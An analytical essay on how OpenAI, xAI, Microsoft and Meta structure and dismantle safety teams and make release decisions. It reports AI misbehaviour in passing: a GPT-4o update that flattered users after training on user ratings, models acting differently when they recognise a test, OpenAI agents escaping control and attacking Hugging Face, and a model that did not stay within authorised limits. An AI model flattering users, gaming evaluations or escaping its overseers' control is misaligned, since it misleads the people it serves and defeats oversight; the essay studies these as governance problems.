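The main lesson from Gujarat for AI companies is that a random sample of safety tests is worth repeating, whoever ran them first. This would work well for a simple test, such as measuring what share of 1,000 dangerous requests a model refuses. Two careful, honest testers should get nearly the same result, so a large gap would reveal carelessness or cheating. The same reasoning applies to whoever pays outside evaluators of AI models.

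Dust has an agreed unit and a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but many dangers of frontier models have neither. Whether a test shows that a model could help a determined attacker depends partly on the tester's skill, and one tester may find a danger in a week that another misses in a month. Paying the first tester a bonus for matching the second's result would then penalise them for finding a rare but real danger. The company also often sets the limit, so even an accurate measurement may not settle whether the model passes.

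Factories also knew their audit dates in advance and could have run their filters harder on those days, which is one reason to make rechecks unannounced. An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as Korzekwa's simulated organisms did. The closest equivalent to an unannounced visit would be examining records of how the model behaves in ordinary use, but the company controls access to them.

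Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy in AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms for hundreds of factories, whereas only a few companies develop frontier models and, as Schuett notes, few people know both AI and auditing. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need a long time to understand a client, as in financial auditing. That seems right for AI companies, although a longer assignment also gives the company more time to win the auditor over. There are also too few AI companies to estimate the effect of a reporting line, as the bank studies did.

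The finding that penalties matter does apply to AI companies. The factories just above the limit had accurate auditors but little reason to fear penalties from the board, and they cleaned up very little. An AI company is in much the same position if its testers report problems honestly and its managers release the model anyway.

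## OpenAI, 2023 to 2026: safety teams formed, dissolved and moved under research

Among AI companies, OpenAI has the longest public record of changing where its safety staff sit in the organization. Most of that record comes from former employees and journalists who spoke to them, so it contains more complaints than accounts of ordinary weeks when the process worked.

| Team | Its job | What became of it |
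|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI more capable than people | OpenAI set it up in July 2023 and closed it in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for very capable AI | OpenAI closed it in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Keeping the company's work in line with its stated mission | OpenAI closed it in February 2026, after 16 months |
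| Preparedness | Assessing whether models could cause a catastrophe | OpenAI set it up in late 2023; the Financial Times reported that it ended in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

### A promise of computing power

When OpenAI announced Superalignment, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. That was a fixed amount, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips, to less than 7% if its supply tripled. The team received less than it was promised, according to a Fortune report cited by Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry.

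Jan Leike explained in his farewell posts that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and he gave his team's occasional struggle to get computing power for its research as one of his reasons for leaving. Dean Ball thought closing the team, Superalignment, was healthy, but his argument about rivalry between engineers and watchdogs doesn't address Leike's complaint about computing power. Superalignment had its own charter and two senior leaders, one of them the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, but it still depended on other managers for chips.

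More people left that summer. In August, Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that nearly half the staff working on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had gone. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, but even a much smaller loss would have left fewer people who knew why earlier safeguards existed.

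In October Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, also resigned. OpenAI moved his staff to other teams, and the economists went to its new chief economist, according to Fortune (2024). This resembles the integrated safety that Ball recommends. But advising on whether the whole company is ready for a more powerful model is hard to divide among teams, because each manager needs advice only about their own part of the company.

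Brundage also objected to limits on what he could publish. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive, had already criticised Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. If a director could get into trouble for this, a researcher several levels below Altman had good reason to be careful.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on Brundage's team, later testified about these years in a federal court in California. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, an account of the hearing, reports testimony that the push to bring products to market had compromised the company's commitment to safety. Campbell saw the change as an employee, but she was testifying in a case brought by Musk, who owns a competitor.

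### The Preparedness team and the advisory group

Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, was the first head of Preparedness. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning without announcing it. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in the spring of 2025 and became what he called an intern on a team that builds healthcare applications. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". That is one anonymous opinion, but two changes of leader in under a year can't have made it easier for the team to stand up to others at the company.

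An OpenAI spokesperson said in April 2025 that the company had distributed preparedness work across several teams and put governance of that work under the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees. Sandhini Agarwal led the group at the time, and its leadership rotates every year. OpenAI said the rotation balances continuity with fresh perspectives. It may also protect against capture, since nobody leads the group for long. But a leader who returns to ordinary work after a year may then report to a manager whose launch she opposed.

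The group can't stop a release. Under the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that month, it advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and the company's leaders decide. They can also decide without the group, so it can't block a launch by delaying its advice. In the three lines model, the group belongs to the second line.

Someone also has to decide when the framework applies and what its words mean. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. In February 2026 the company classed GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cyber risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without following its own safety commitments, which California law had made binding.

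The argument came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this didn't reach the framework's higher "Critical" level, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked. One possible answer was that the threshold requires a more severe attack, such as one that gives deep control of a computer's operating system. Both readings may be defensible, so whoever interprets the standard also partly decides what it requires, and at OpenAI that person works for the company that wants to release the model.

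### A board committee that can stop a release

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he was back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The directors' formal authority to remove him was not enough to make the decision last.

In May 2024, soon after closing Superalignment, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee of the board. Altman was to lead it (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*), and its members included two other directors, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman (Roth, *OpenAI has a new safety team*). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. It also included several of the company's technical leaders, so at first it consisted largely of people whose decisions it was supposed to examine.

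The committee became more independent in September 2024. Altman left it, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who had recently joined the board, became its chair. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were resolved. When the company restructured in October 2025, its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware kept the committee under the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and let it halt a release even if the model met the company's thresholds.

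On paper, the committee is the strongest check on a launch that OpenAI has had. It can act without the product managers' consent and apply a stricter standard than theirs. But Kolter and his colleagues are part-time directors who need someone to tell them when a test goes badly, and the staff who run the tests answer to the company's executives.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well the committee works by counting the releases it stops. If managers expect it to refuse a dangerous model, they won't propose one, and the committee will stop nothing, just as it would if it approved everything.

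### From the chief executive to the head of research

OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". He resigned in July. The Next Web calls the team the successor to Superalignment, though its work was much less technical. A month before the team closed, Andrea Vallone, who founded OpenAI's model policy research team, joined Anthropic to work under Leike, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. She had spent the previous year working on how models should respond to users who become emotionally dependent on them.

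In the spring, Altman told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to raise capital and build data centres, The Information reported. Safety went to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, the president, according to Intelligibberish's summary of the report, *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*.

Altman was hardly a neutral overseer, since he wanted releases as much as anyone. In an April 2026 investigation summarised by Tech Brew, the New Yorker alleged that he had repeatedly put safety commitments aside. The magazine drew on memos by Sutskever and notes by Dario Amodei, who had both left OpenAI. Amodei now runs Anthropic. But as chief executive, Altman was also responsible for lawsuits, regulators and the company's reputation, which gave him some reasons to delay a model that a head of research has to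 a lesser degree. However, a chief executive busy raising money may have little time for a test report, and Chen was much closer to the work.

Splitting safety from security also created a problem. Keeping an AI agent inside its test environment requires both people who understand what the model may try and people who understand the network. After the split, the first manager these two groups shared was Altman. Brockman's position became more awkward in July, when he permanently took over the ChatGPT business after its previous head, Fidji Simo, left. He was now responsible for both security and the company's main product.

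### The reorganisation of July 2026

Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told colleagues in early July that he was leaving OpenAI after about five years. The company placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who had been a vice-president of research and head of alignment, and made her vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Glaese reports to Chen, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*.

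In a memo explaining the change, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had made it harder than ever to coordinate safety work. He said in a statement to Wired that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

This is a good argument for involving safety staff early. If testers discover during training that a model has begun to hide some of its actions, researchers can still change the training. If the testers find out a week before launch, the company can only add a filter, postpone the release or accept the risk. The Financial Times had reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, a description the company called unfair. If the report was even roughly right, Chen was trying to solve a real problem.

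But Chen took the faster schedule as given. Research leaders have a large say in how fast the company trains and releases models, and part of a safety team's job is to tell them when the pace leaves too little time for testing. A head of safety who reports to them can say so, but the people who chose the pace then decide whether to slow down.

The merger also changed who settles disagreements between researchers and safety testers at OpenAI. The first person above both sides used to be the chief executive and is now a vice-president, Glaese. If a researcher wants chips for another training run and a tester wants the same chips for an evaluation, she can decide between them the same day. That is convenient, and most such disputes probably deserve no more attention. But she could also settle a serious dispute without Altman or the board's committee ever hearing of it, which NASA's separate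 chains of command were meant to prevent.

Glaese's background counts in OpenAI's favour. She came from alignment, so the company put a safety specialist in charge of a combined group, not someone who had only built products. She may well defend the safety teams better than a separate executive with less technical standing could. But the reporting line will remain after she leaves, and her successor may not defend them as well.

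The departures alone do not show that OpenAI was cutting back on safety to launch products faster. Gizmodo remarked on the high turnover among the company's safety leaders, but also wrote that there was no direct evidence for that suspicion. Many executives outside safety left around the same time. In Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, one unnamed source describes the exits as an overdue removal of weak leaders before the company sold shares to the public.

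Agarwal, Achiam and Heidecke all left within a few weeks of each other. An interim head who has just started will find it harder to refuse a launch than someone whose judgement the researchers already trust.

The attack on Hugging Face came within days of Wired's report on the reorganisation. The merger was too recent to have caused the breach or to have had a fair chance of preventing it. But safety had been under Chen since the spring, and California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaping agents in the weeks before the attack. No court has tested the allegation, which appears in the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026. If it is true, the next question is whether anyone in the safety teams saw the signs and whom they told.

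### Whether OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed the Preparedness team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. According to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, Brockman said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". One source told the Financial Times that staff were increasingly anxious that the company wasn't paying enough attention.

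OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. OpenAI had hired Dylan Scandinaro as head of Preparedness earlier in the year. He was still in the post when Heidecke's exit became public, as Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted, but no longer held it by August. This was the only change to the team, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), which apologised for its earlier version of the story.

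The Financial Times didn't withdraw its report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, pointed out that both accounts describe specialists for each kind of risk working under Jain. They disagree about whether that is still a team. An OpenAI spokesperson had described a similar arrangement sixteen months earlier, with preparedness work spread across several groups, so the change in July may have been smaller than the headlines suggested.

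Constantin worried that nobody now had the whole picture. Whether that is true depends on Jain. A model might fall just short of both the limit for cyberattacks and the limit for improving other AI systems. Each specialist could correctly report that it passed, but someone would still have to ask whether a model that can break into computers and also make itself better at it is more dangerous than either result suggests. A head of Preparedness would naturally have asked that. Jain can ask too, but she also has to run all the other safety systems.

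David Robinson, who led a team responsible for transparency about OpenAI's safety systems, resigned in late September, according to Sputnik's *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and its article relays reports from other media. The headline overstates Robinson's role by calling him OpenAI's safety head.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

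On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Customers liked the new version, but testers had doubts about it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's unusually frank account, describes the update as sycophantic: it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release was completed.

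The problem began in training, where OpenAI scores a model's answers and reinforces the ones that score well. For this update, it added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how a sensible addition can do this. An honest answer gets 8 points from the main score and 5 from users, and a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.7 to 6.3. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. The flattering answer takes the lead once ratings make up more than a third of the total, and the engineers would see no sign in the training that they had passed that point.

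In OpenAI's usual tests before the release, the model did well on automatic evaluations, and a small number of trial users seemed to like it. Specialists who talked to the model were less happy, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the automatic evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the specialists' concerns and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

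OpenAI relied on user approval both in training the model and in the trial. A model that has learned to please people will probably please the people in a trial, so the trial result was much less reassuring than it appeared. Only the expert testers judged the model by something other than user approval.

Like Roger Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, the testers had a concern they couldn't quantify. If OpenAI had required proof of safety, their doubts would have been enough to delay the update until someone had built a test for sycophancy. OpenAI later moved partway towards such a rule by promising to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement.

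In its account, OpenAI doesn't say who the testers reported to or whether any of them belonged to the safety teams, so all this is only limited evidence for giving safety staff more power. Independent staff with the same vague unease might also have backed down. OpenAI also doesn't say how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. If they had doubts about half the updates and only one in twenty was bad, always following their advice would have delayed many harmless improvements.

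The Safety Advisory Group might not have caught the problem either, because the Preparedness Framework deals with catastrophic risks. The version OpenAI published ten days before the update dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked. Letting the product team go ahead and correcting the update later was a fairly reasonable approach here, because the company could withdraw the update within about a day.

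### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal alignment tests found that the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Critics had doubted that the merged organisation could make such a decision. On 28 September, Reuters relayed the Wall Street Journal's report of the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

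Chen could fairly cite this. Safety and research had been under one vice-president for less than three months when the tests found a problem and the company gave up a launch. If safety staff had lost all their leverage in July, OpenAI would probably have added a filter and released the model anyway.

The timing makes the case much weaker, however. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and promised better controls on its agents. California opened a formal investigation into the attack in September and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Even an executive who cared only about the share price would have been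 reckless to release a model that had just failed a test for staying within its limits.

Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that OpenAI's safety staff have real power over releases and that they have none. To use invented numbers, in an ordinary month the company would shelve a model like this 60% of the time if the staff had real power and 20% of the time if they had none. After a scandal, the figures would be 95% and 90%, because almost any company would be careful. If the company shelves the model in an ordinary month, the outsider should raise her estimate that the staff have real power from 50% to 75%. If it does so after a scandal, she should raise it only to 51%.

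The outcome also doesn't show who insisted on it. Jain may have had to fight for the decision, or Glaese may have made it without argument, which would be the best evidence for integration. Altman might have made the same choice if he had read the test results with no safety staff present.

We can't learn much about reporting lines by comparing the two releases, because too much else had changed. In 2025 the testers had a vague feeling about a chatbot's tone, while in 2026 they had a measured failure in a model, and related models had recently attacked another company. The managers of 2025 might also have stopped the launch if they had had evidence as clear as that.

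The public learns of a release that goes badly or a cancellation that someone leaks, but it doesn't usually learn that a safety lead asked for two more weeks, or whether the request was granted. It also doesn't hear about the delays that turned out to be pointless, which the builders' side would need as evidence that safety staff obstruct useful work.

There may be many hidden cases. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company has refused to give details of all of them. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and commissioned an independent one, and that every major AI developer had found similar problems. A list of those incidents, showing when each safety team learned of each one and what managers did next, would reveal more about the reorganisation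 than all the departures have. Some of that information may come from four outside assessors. OpenAI promised them "deep access" in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

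## xAI, Microsoft and Meta: safety decisions left to product teams

OpenAI put its safety teams under research but kept the specialists and a board committee that can halt a release. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, argues that a company doesn't need a safety department. Microsoft and Meta fall between the two. Both employ people to review products for risk but have handed more of the decisions to engineers.

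### Musk's case against safety departments

In February 2026, former employees told The Verge that xAI neglected safety. Musk replied on X that "everyone's job is safety" and that it was not "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams and make the safest car and rocket, in a part of the reply quoted by the pseudonymous blogger Moth in *Half of xAI's Co-Founders Are Gone. The Safety Team Went With Them*.

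Musk's complaint about powerless departments has some merit. The Columbia inquiry found that NASA's safety staff could do little more than approve what the shuttle programme wanted, and having no safety office may be better than having one that only makes outsiders think somebody is checking. But the inquiry recommended giving the safety staff money and authority, and Musk doesn't explain why xAI couldn't do the same.

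He doesn't deny that AI is dangerous. In September 2026 he called the danger "very significant at this point", according to Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*

### Safety staff at Tesla and SpaceX

The claim about Musk's other companies is false if taken literally. Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team, and SpaceX has staff for flight safety and mission assurance. In 2021 SpaceX put William Gerstenmaier, who had run human spaceflight at NASA, in charge of build and flight reliability. Musk may have meant only that neither company has a separate department that can veto designs, a claim that is harder to check.

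The claim about the safest car has partial support. Teslarati, a website that covers Tesla, reported that the Model 3 was the safest new car in Europe for 2025 in tests by Euro NCAP, an independent crash-testing body. But that result covers one model in one market, and a crash test can't show whether Tesla's driver-assistance software, the part of the car most like an AI model, is safe to rely on. In a 2025 memorandum, minority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee estimated Tesla's potential liability for allegedly false or misleading statements about that software at $1.19 billion.

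SpaceX's record of flying astronauts is better evidence for Musk. However, NASA spent years checking the company's Dragon capsule before certifying it in 2020, and could have refused to put a crew on board. SpaceX also needs a licence from the FAA for each launch. The Senate memorandum lists $633,009 in fines over SpaceX's failure to follow launch requirements in 2023. In one case, the FAA said SpaceX had used an unapproved control room and skipped a readiness poll two hours before launch.

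Musk's companies have a less impressive record on protecting their own workers. The memorandum lists 29 citations from federal workplace inspectors against SpaceX, Tesla and The Boring Company, with fines totaling $713,114. Marisa Taylor of Reuters reports that Lonnie LeBlanc died after a gust blew him off a truck at a SpaceX site in Texas. He was sitting on a load of foam insulation because his crew had no straps to hold it down. Inspectors found that SpaceX had failed to protect him. Workplace injuries differ from dangerous products, and these figures don't show whether other manufacturers do better, but a safety officer would ordinarily make sure that a site has straps.

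Outsiders test both of the products Musk cites, and SpaceX can't fly NASA's astronauts without NASA's approval. These examples give some support to letting engineers take charge of safety when an outside body can reject their work. No outside body had that power over Grok, xAI's chatbot, before its public release.

### The documented problems with Grok

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety tests. At a summit in Seoul the year before, it had joined other developers in promising to be open about its risk assessments, Fortune (2025) reported. The company also had to change Grok that summer after the chatbot praised Hitler on X, as Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, recounts.

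In late December, X users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs. Moth reports that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour during one day in January, or some 160,000 that day. X first restricted image generation to paying users. xAI later said it had updated Grok to block sexual images of people who hadn't consented.

The European Union opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened one under its own powers. California ordered xAI to stop, and India issued a formal order, according to Blasting News' *xAI* (2026). Moth adds that Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines banned the chatbot. All of these authorities acted after the images had spread. A tester with a few photographs could have found the problem in an hour before launch, but somebody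 had to ask for the test and be willing to delay the feature over the result. The women in the photographs weren't necessarily xAI's customers, so they had no way to object until the harm was done.

xAI still had some safety staff at the time of the scandal, so the scandal is not a clean test of Musk's view. Nolan reports that Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who left in February 2026, had led both research and safety. Norman Mu, who left the same week, wrote in a farewell post quoted by Moth that he had led the safety team through its first risk management framework and its first model cards, which describe a model's tests and limits. If so, safety specialists produced the documents that critics had said were missing when Grok 4 came out.

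However, the team had only a few people, according to a Washington Post investigation cited in HuffPost Greece's *Αποκάλυψη Washington Post*. A team that small can write a framework, but it can't test every new feature of a chatbot and an image generator, especially if nobody has to wait for it to finish.

### What former employees allege

Much of the harsher criticism comes from two former employees The Verge didn't name. One called safety a "dead org" at xAI. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk wanted a less restrained model because he equated safety with censorship, according to Tangermann in *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company’s Carelessness*. Musk said some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. "Zero" is probably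 an exaggeration, given Mu's account of his team, but neither side has published anything showing how xAI reviewed a release.

The Washington Post, also relying on former staff, reported that Musk pressed for new measures of success, such as how many seconds people spent using Grok, and that xAI loosened its filters on sexual content despite internal warnings about the legal and ethical risks. If the account is accurate, this is a textbook case of the multitask problem that Holmström and Milgrom described, because xAI strongly rewarded what it could count.

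Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company in a California court in June 2026, claiming he had repeatedly told his supervisors that it wasn't prioritizing safety. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Kim said in his complaint he feared Grok could stir up discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction.

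If Kim's account is true, it weakens Musk's argument more than the anonymous complaints do. Kim was an engineer who treated safety as part of his job, as Musk says everyone at xAI should, and his colleagues would have seen what happened to him. No court has ruled on the claim, and he filed it days before SpaceX, xAI's owner, was due to go public, when bad publicity could do the most damage. Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reported that a former xAI engineer, very probably Kim, repeated the allegations to the New York City Council that autumn.

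xAI has changed a great deal since the scandal. In March 2026 Musk said that the company "wasn't built right" and that he was rebuilding it from the ground up, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*. By May, all 11 of his original cofounders had left, Fortune (2026) reported. The structure he announced in February reportedly had no place for a safety team. Sharing responsibility among all engineers works best when they stay long enough to learn how the product fails, and at xAI many of the most experienced people had gone.

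### Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft sells products based on OpenAI's models, and the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review them. In its response to the British government's AI summit, Microsoft (2023) says that the companies agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crosses one goes to the DSB before it is first released or used in a further product, and the review includes finding out what the model can do. The process began in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

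An internal message about OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E, gives a less formal picture of how the board worked. *Engineering vs. policy tensions (DALL·E and DSB)* reproduces the message without an author, date or origin, so it may not be authentic. It reads as if a senior manager wrote it to settle a quarrel. The writer won't tolerate product teams who see the DSB as "a preventer of progress", or reviewers who think product teams are reckless because they are under pressure to launch.

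The writer then says that the DSB identifies the problem and the engineers choose how to fix it. On mitigations, the safeguards that reduce a risk, "the DSB's job is advisory". This division is sensible in many cases, because the engineers know whether a filter will slow the product down or break something else. Reviewers who insisted on a particular filter would be doing the engineers' job badly.

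But the message doesn't make clear who decides whether the fix is good enough. Suppose the DSB finds that an image model produces something gruesome in response to 5% of innocent requests, and the engineers add a filter that cuts the rate to 1%. If the DSB can reject 1% as too high, it sets the safety standard and the engineers choose how to meet it. The DSB has only pointed out a problem if the engineers make that decision. The writer seems to keep it for managers, saying "I'm fine taking some risk" as long as users don't see anything "outright egregious".

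The message also suggests releasing a product with imperfect safeguards to a restricted group of users while engineers work on better ones. In a hypothetical trial where 10,000 people each make 20 requests a day and 1% of the results are gruesome, users would see 2,000 gruesome images a day, compared with 2 million if the product had 10 million users. The trial would still produce 200,000 results a day to learn from, far more than a few testers could. This is a good way to test an image generator if the company waits for a better filter before expanding the trial, but not a model that could help someone build a weapon, because even one user in a small group might build one.

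### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft skipped the board's review at least once. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the DSB's approval. He said this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it conceded that a small trial had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the board hadn't reviewed the trial beforehand.

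The trial apparently did little harm, and it was the kind of restricted release that the message about DALL·E recommends. But it showed a weakness in the arrangement, because a board that relies on product teams to submit their models can't object to a launch it doesn't know about. Microsoft could have prevented this with a technical control, such as software that blocks a model from serving customers until a reviewer unlocks it.

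### The end of the ethics and society team

Microsoft also had an ethics and society team, which helped product teams consider possible harms as they designed products. At its largest, in 2020, the team had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022 the company cut it to about seven. The remaining members had recently been working on the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

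At a meeting after the cut, John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI, told the team that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were applying "very very high" pressure to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. When a team member asked him to reconsider, he refused, citing that pressure. The Decoder reports that Microsoft presented the reorganisation as moving responsibility to product teams rather than as the end of the group. The seven remaining members had little power to push their plans through, and Microsoft laid them off in March 2023.

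Dean Ball recommends putting ethicists in product teams, and some of those Microsoft moved there from its central team in 2022 may have done useful work. But the reason Montgomery gave for the move was speed, and a manager who has just heard that from the top of the company will probably not give a new ethicist much time to raise objections. Microsoft could have made a stronger case by saying what share of the product teams' time would go to the ethics team's former work.

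A product engineer who found a danger could also struggle to get it fixed. Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested DALL·E 3 on his own initiative and concluded that people could get round its safeguards to make harmful images. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general that Microsoft had known about the weaknesses. Microsoft replied that it had robust internal channels for such reports and had recommended that he use them, according to GeekWire. Finding the problem didn't require a safety specialist, but Jones had no authority over the product's release.

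Microsoft still had central staff for AI risk after it closed its ethics team. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), which has a foreword by Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, sets out to explain how the company decides on releases. The *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a new lab, AI Frontiers, that works on capability, efficiency and safety together. Combining them may suit research, where the three overlap, but it doesn't replace a reviewer who can refuse a release.

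### Meta's Responsible AI team

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The Information reported that most of the members moved to the group that builds generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe AI development and that the members would still support this work across the company.

The team had existed since 2019, but reports at the time said it had little autonomy. It had to negotiate with many other groups before it could put a proposal into practice. Its members may therefore have gained influence by joining the people who wrote the code. But they lost a manager whose job was to defend their work, and anyone outside the product group would now find it harder to learn what they had advised.

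### Automated risk reviews at Meta

A change at Meta in 2025 affected many more products. Until then, nearly every new feature needed approval before launch from human reviewers, who checked it for risks to privacy, children and public debate. In May 2025, NPR reported on internal documents in which Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews.

Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision from software, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met those requirements. People no longer review projects by default. They still review some, such as those with a new kind of risk, but the product team often decides whether to ask for a human review.

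Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions so that its experts could concentrate on new and difficult ones, and that it audited the automated decisions. This is a serious argument, as an invented example shows. A company makes 1,000 changes a year, 50 of them dangerous, and its reviewers have 2,000 hours. If they review every change, they can spend two hours on each and catch 60% of the dangerous ones. If software sends them only 100 changes, they can spend 20 hours on each and catch 90% of the dangerous ones among those 100.

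| | Dangerous changes that people see | Dangerous changes they catch |
|---|---|---|
| People review everything | 50 | 30 |
| Software passes on most of the dangerous changes | 40 | 36 |
| Software passes on fewer than half | 20 | 18 |

Automation makes this company safer if the software flags at least 34 of the 50 dangerous changes. But the software relies entirely on the questionnaire answers, and the people who write them want to launch. Even an honest engineer will answer that a feature poses no new risk if they have never thought about how a stalker might use it.

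Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, made a similar objection to NPR. He said that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. He had seen such self-assessments turn into box-ticking that missed significant risks. He supported some automation but thought the quality of reviews would suffer if Meta took it too far. NPR also found that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people, which are hard to call low-risk.

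Meta's promise to audit the automated decisions is therefore the most important part of the plan. The Gujarat experiment suggests that people should review a random sample of the changes the software cleared, without relying on the questionnaire, and that Meta should hold the product team responsible for what it left out. Meta would also need to keep enough reviewers to do this, but in October 2025 it cut jobs in its risk organisation and told the staff that automated checks had replaced much of their manual work.

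Human review didn't guarantee good decisions at Meta either. In August 2025 Reuters obtained the company's rules for its chatbots, which allowed them to have romantic conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

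## Anthropic: a safety officer and a trust that appoints directors

Seven people who had left OpenAI together founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its alignment researchers work with the teams that train its models. As formal checks, a designated officer applies its main safety policy, and an outside trust elects most of its board. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the company's claim to a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing".

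### What the Responsible Scaling Officer decides

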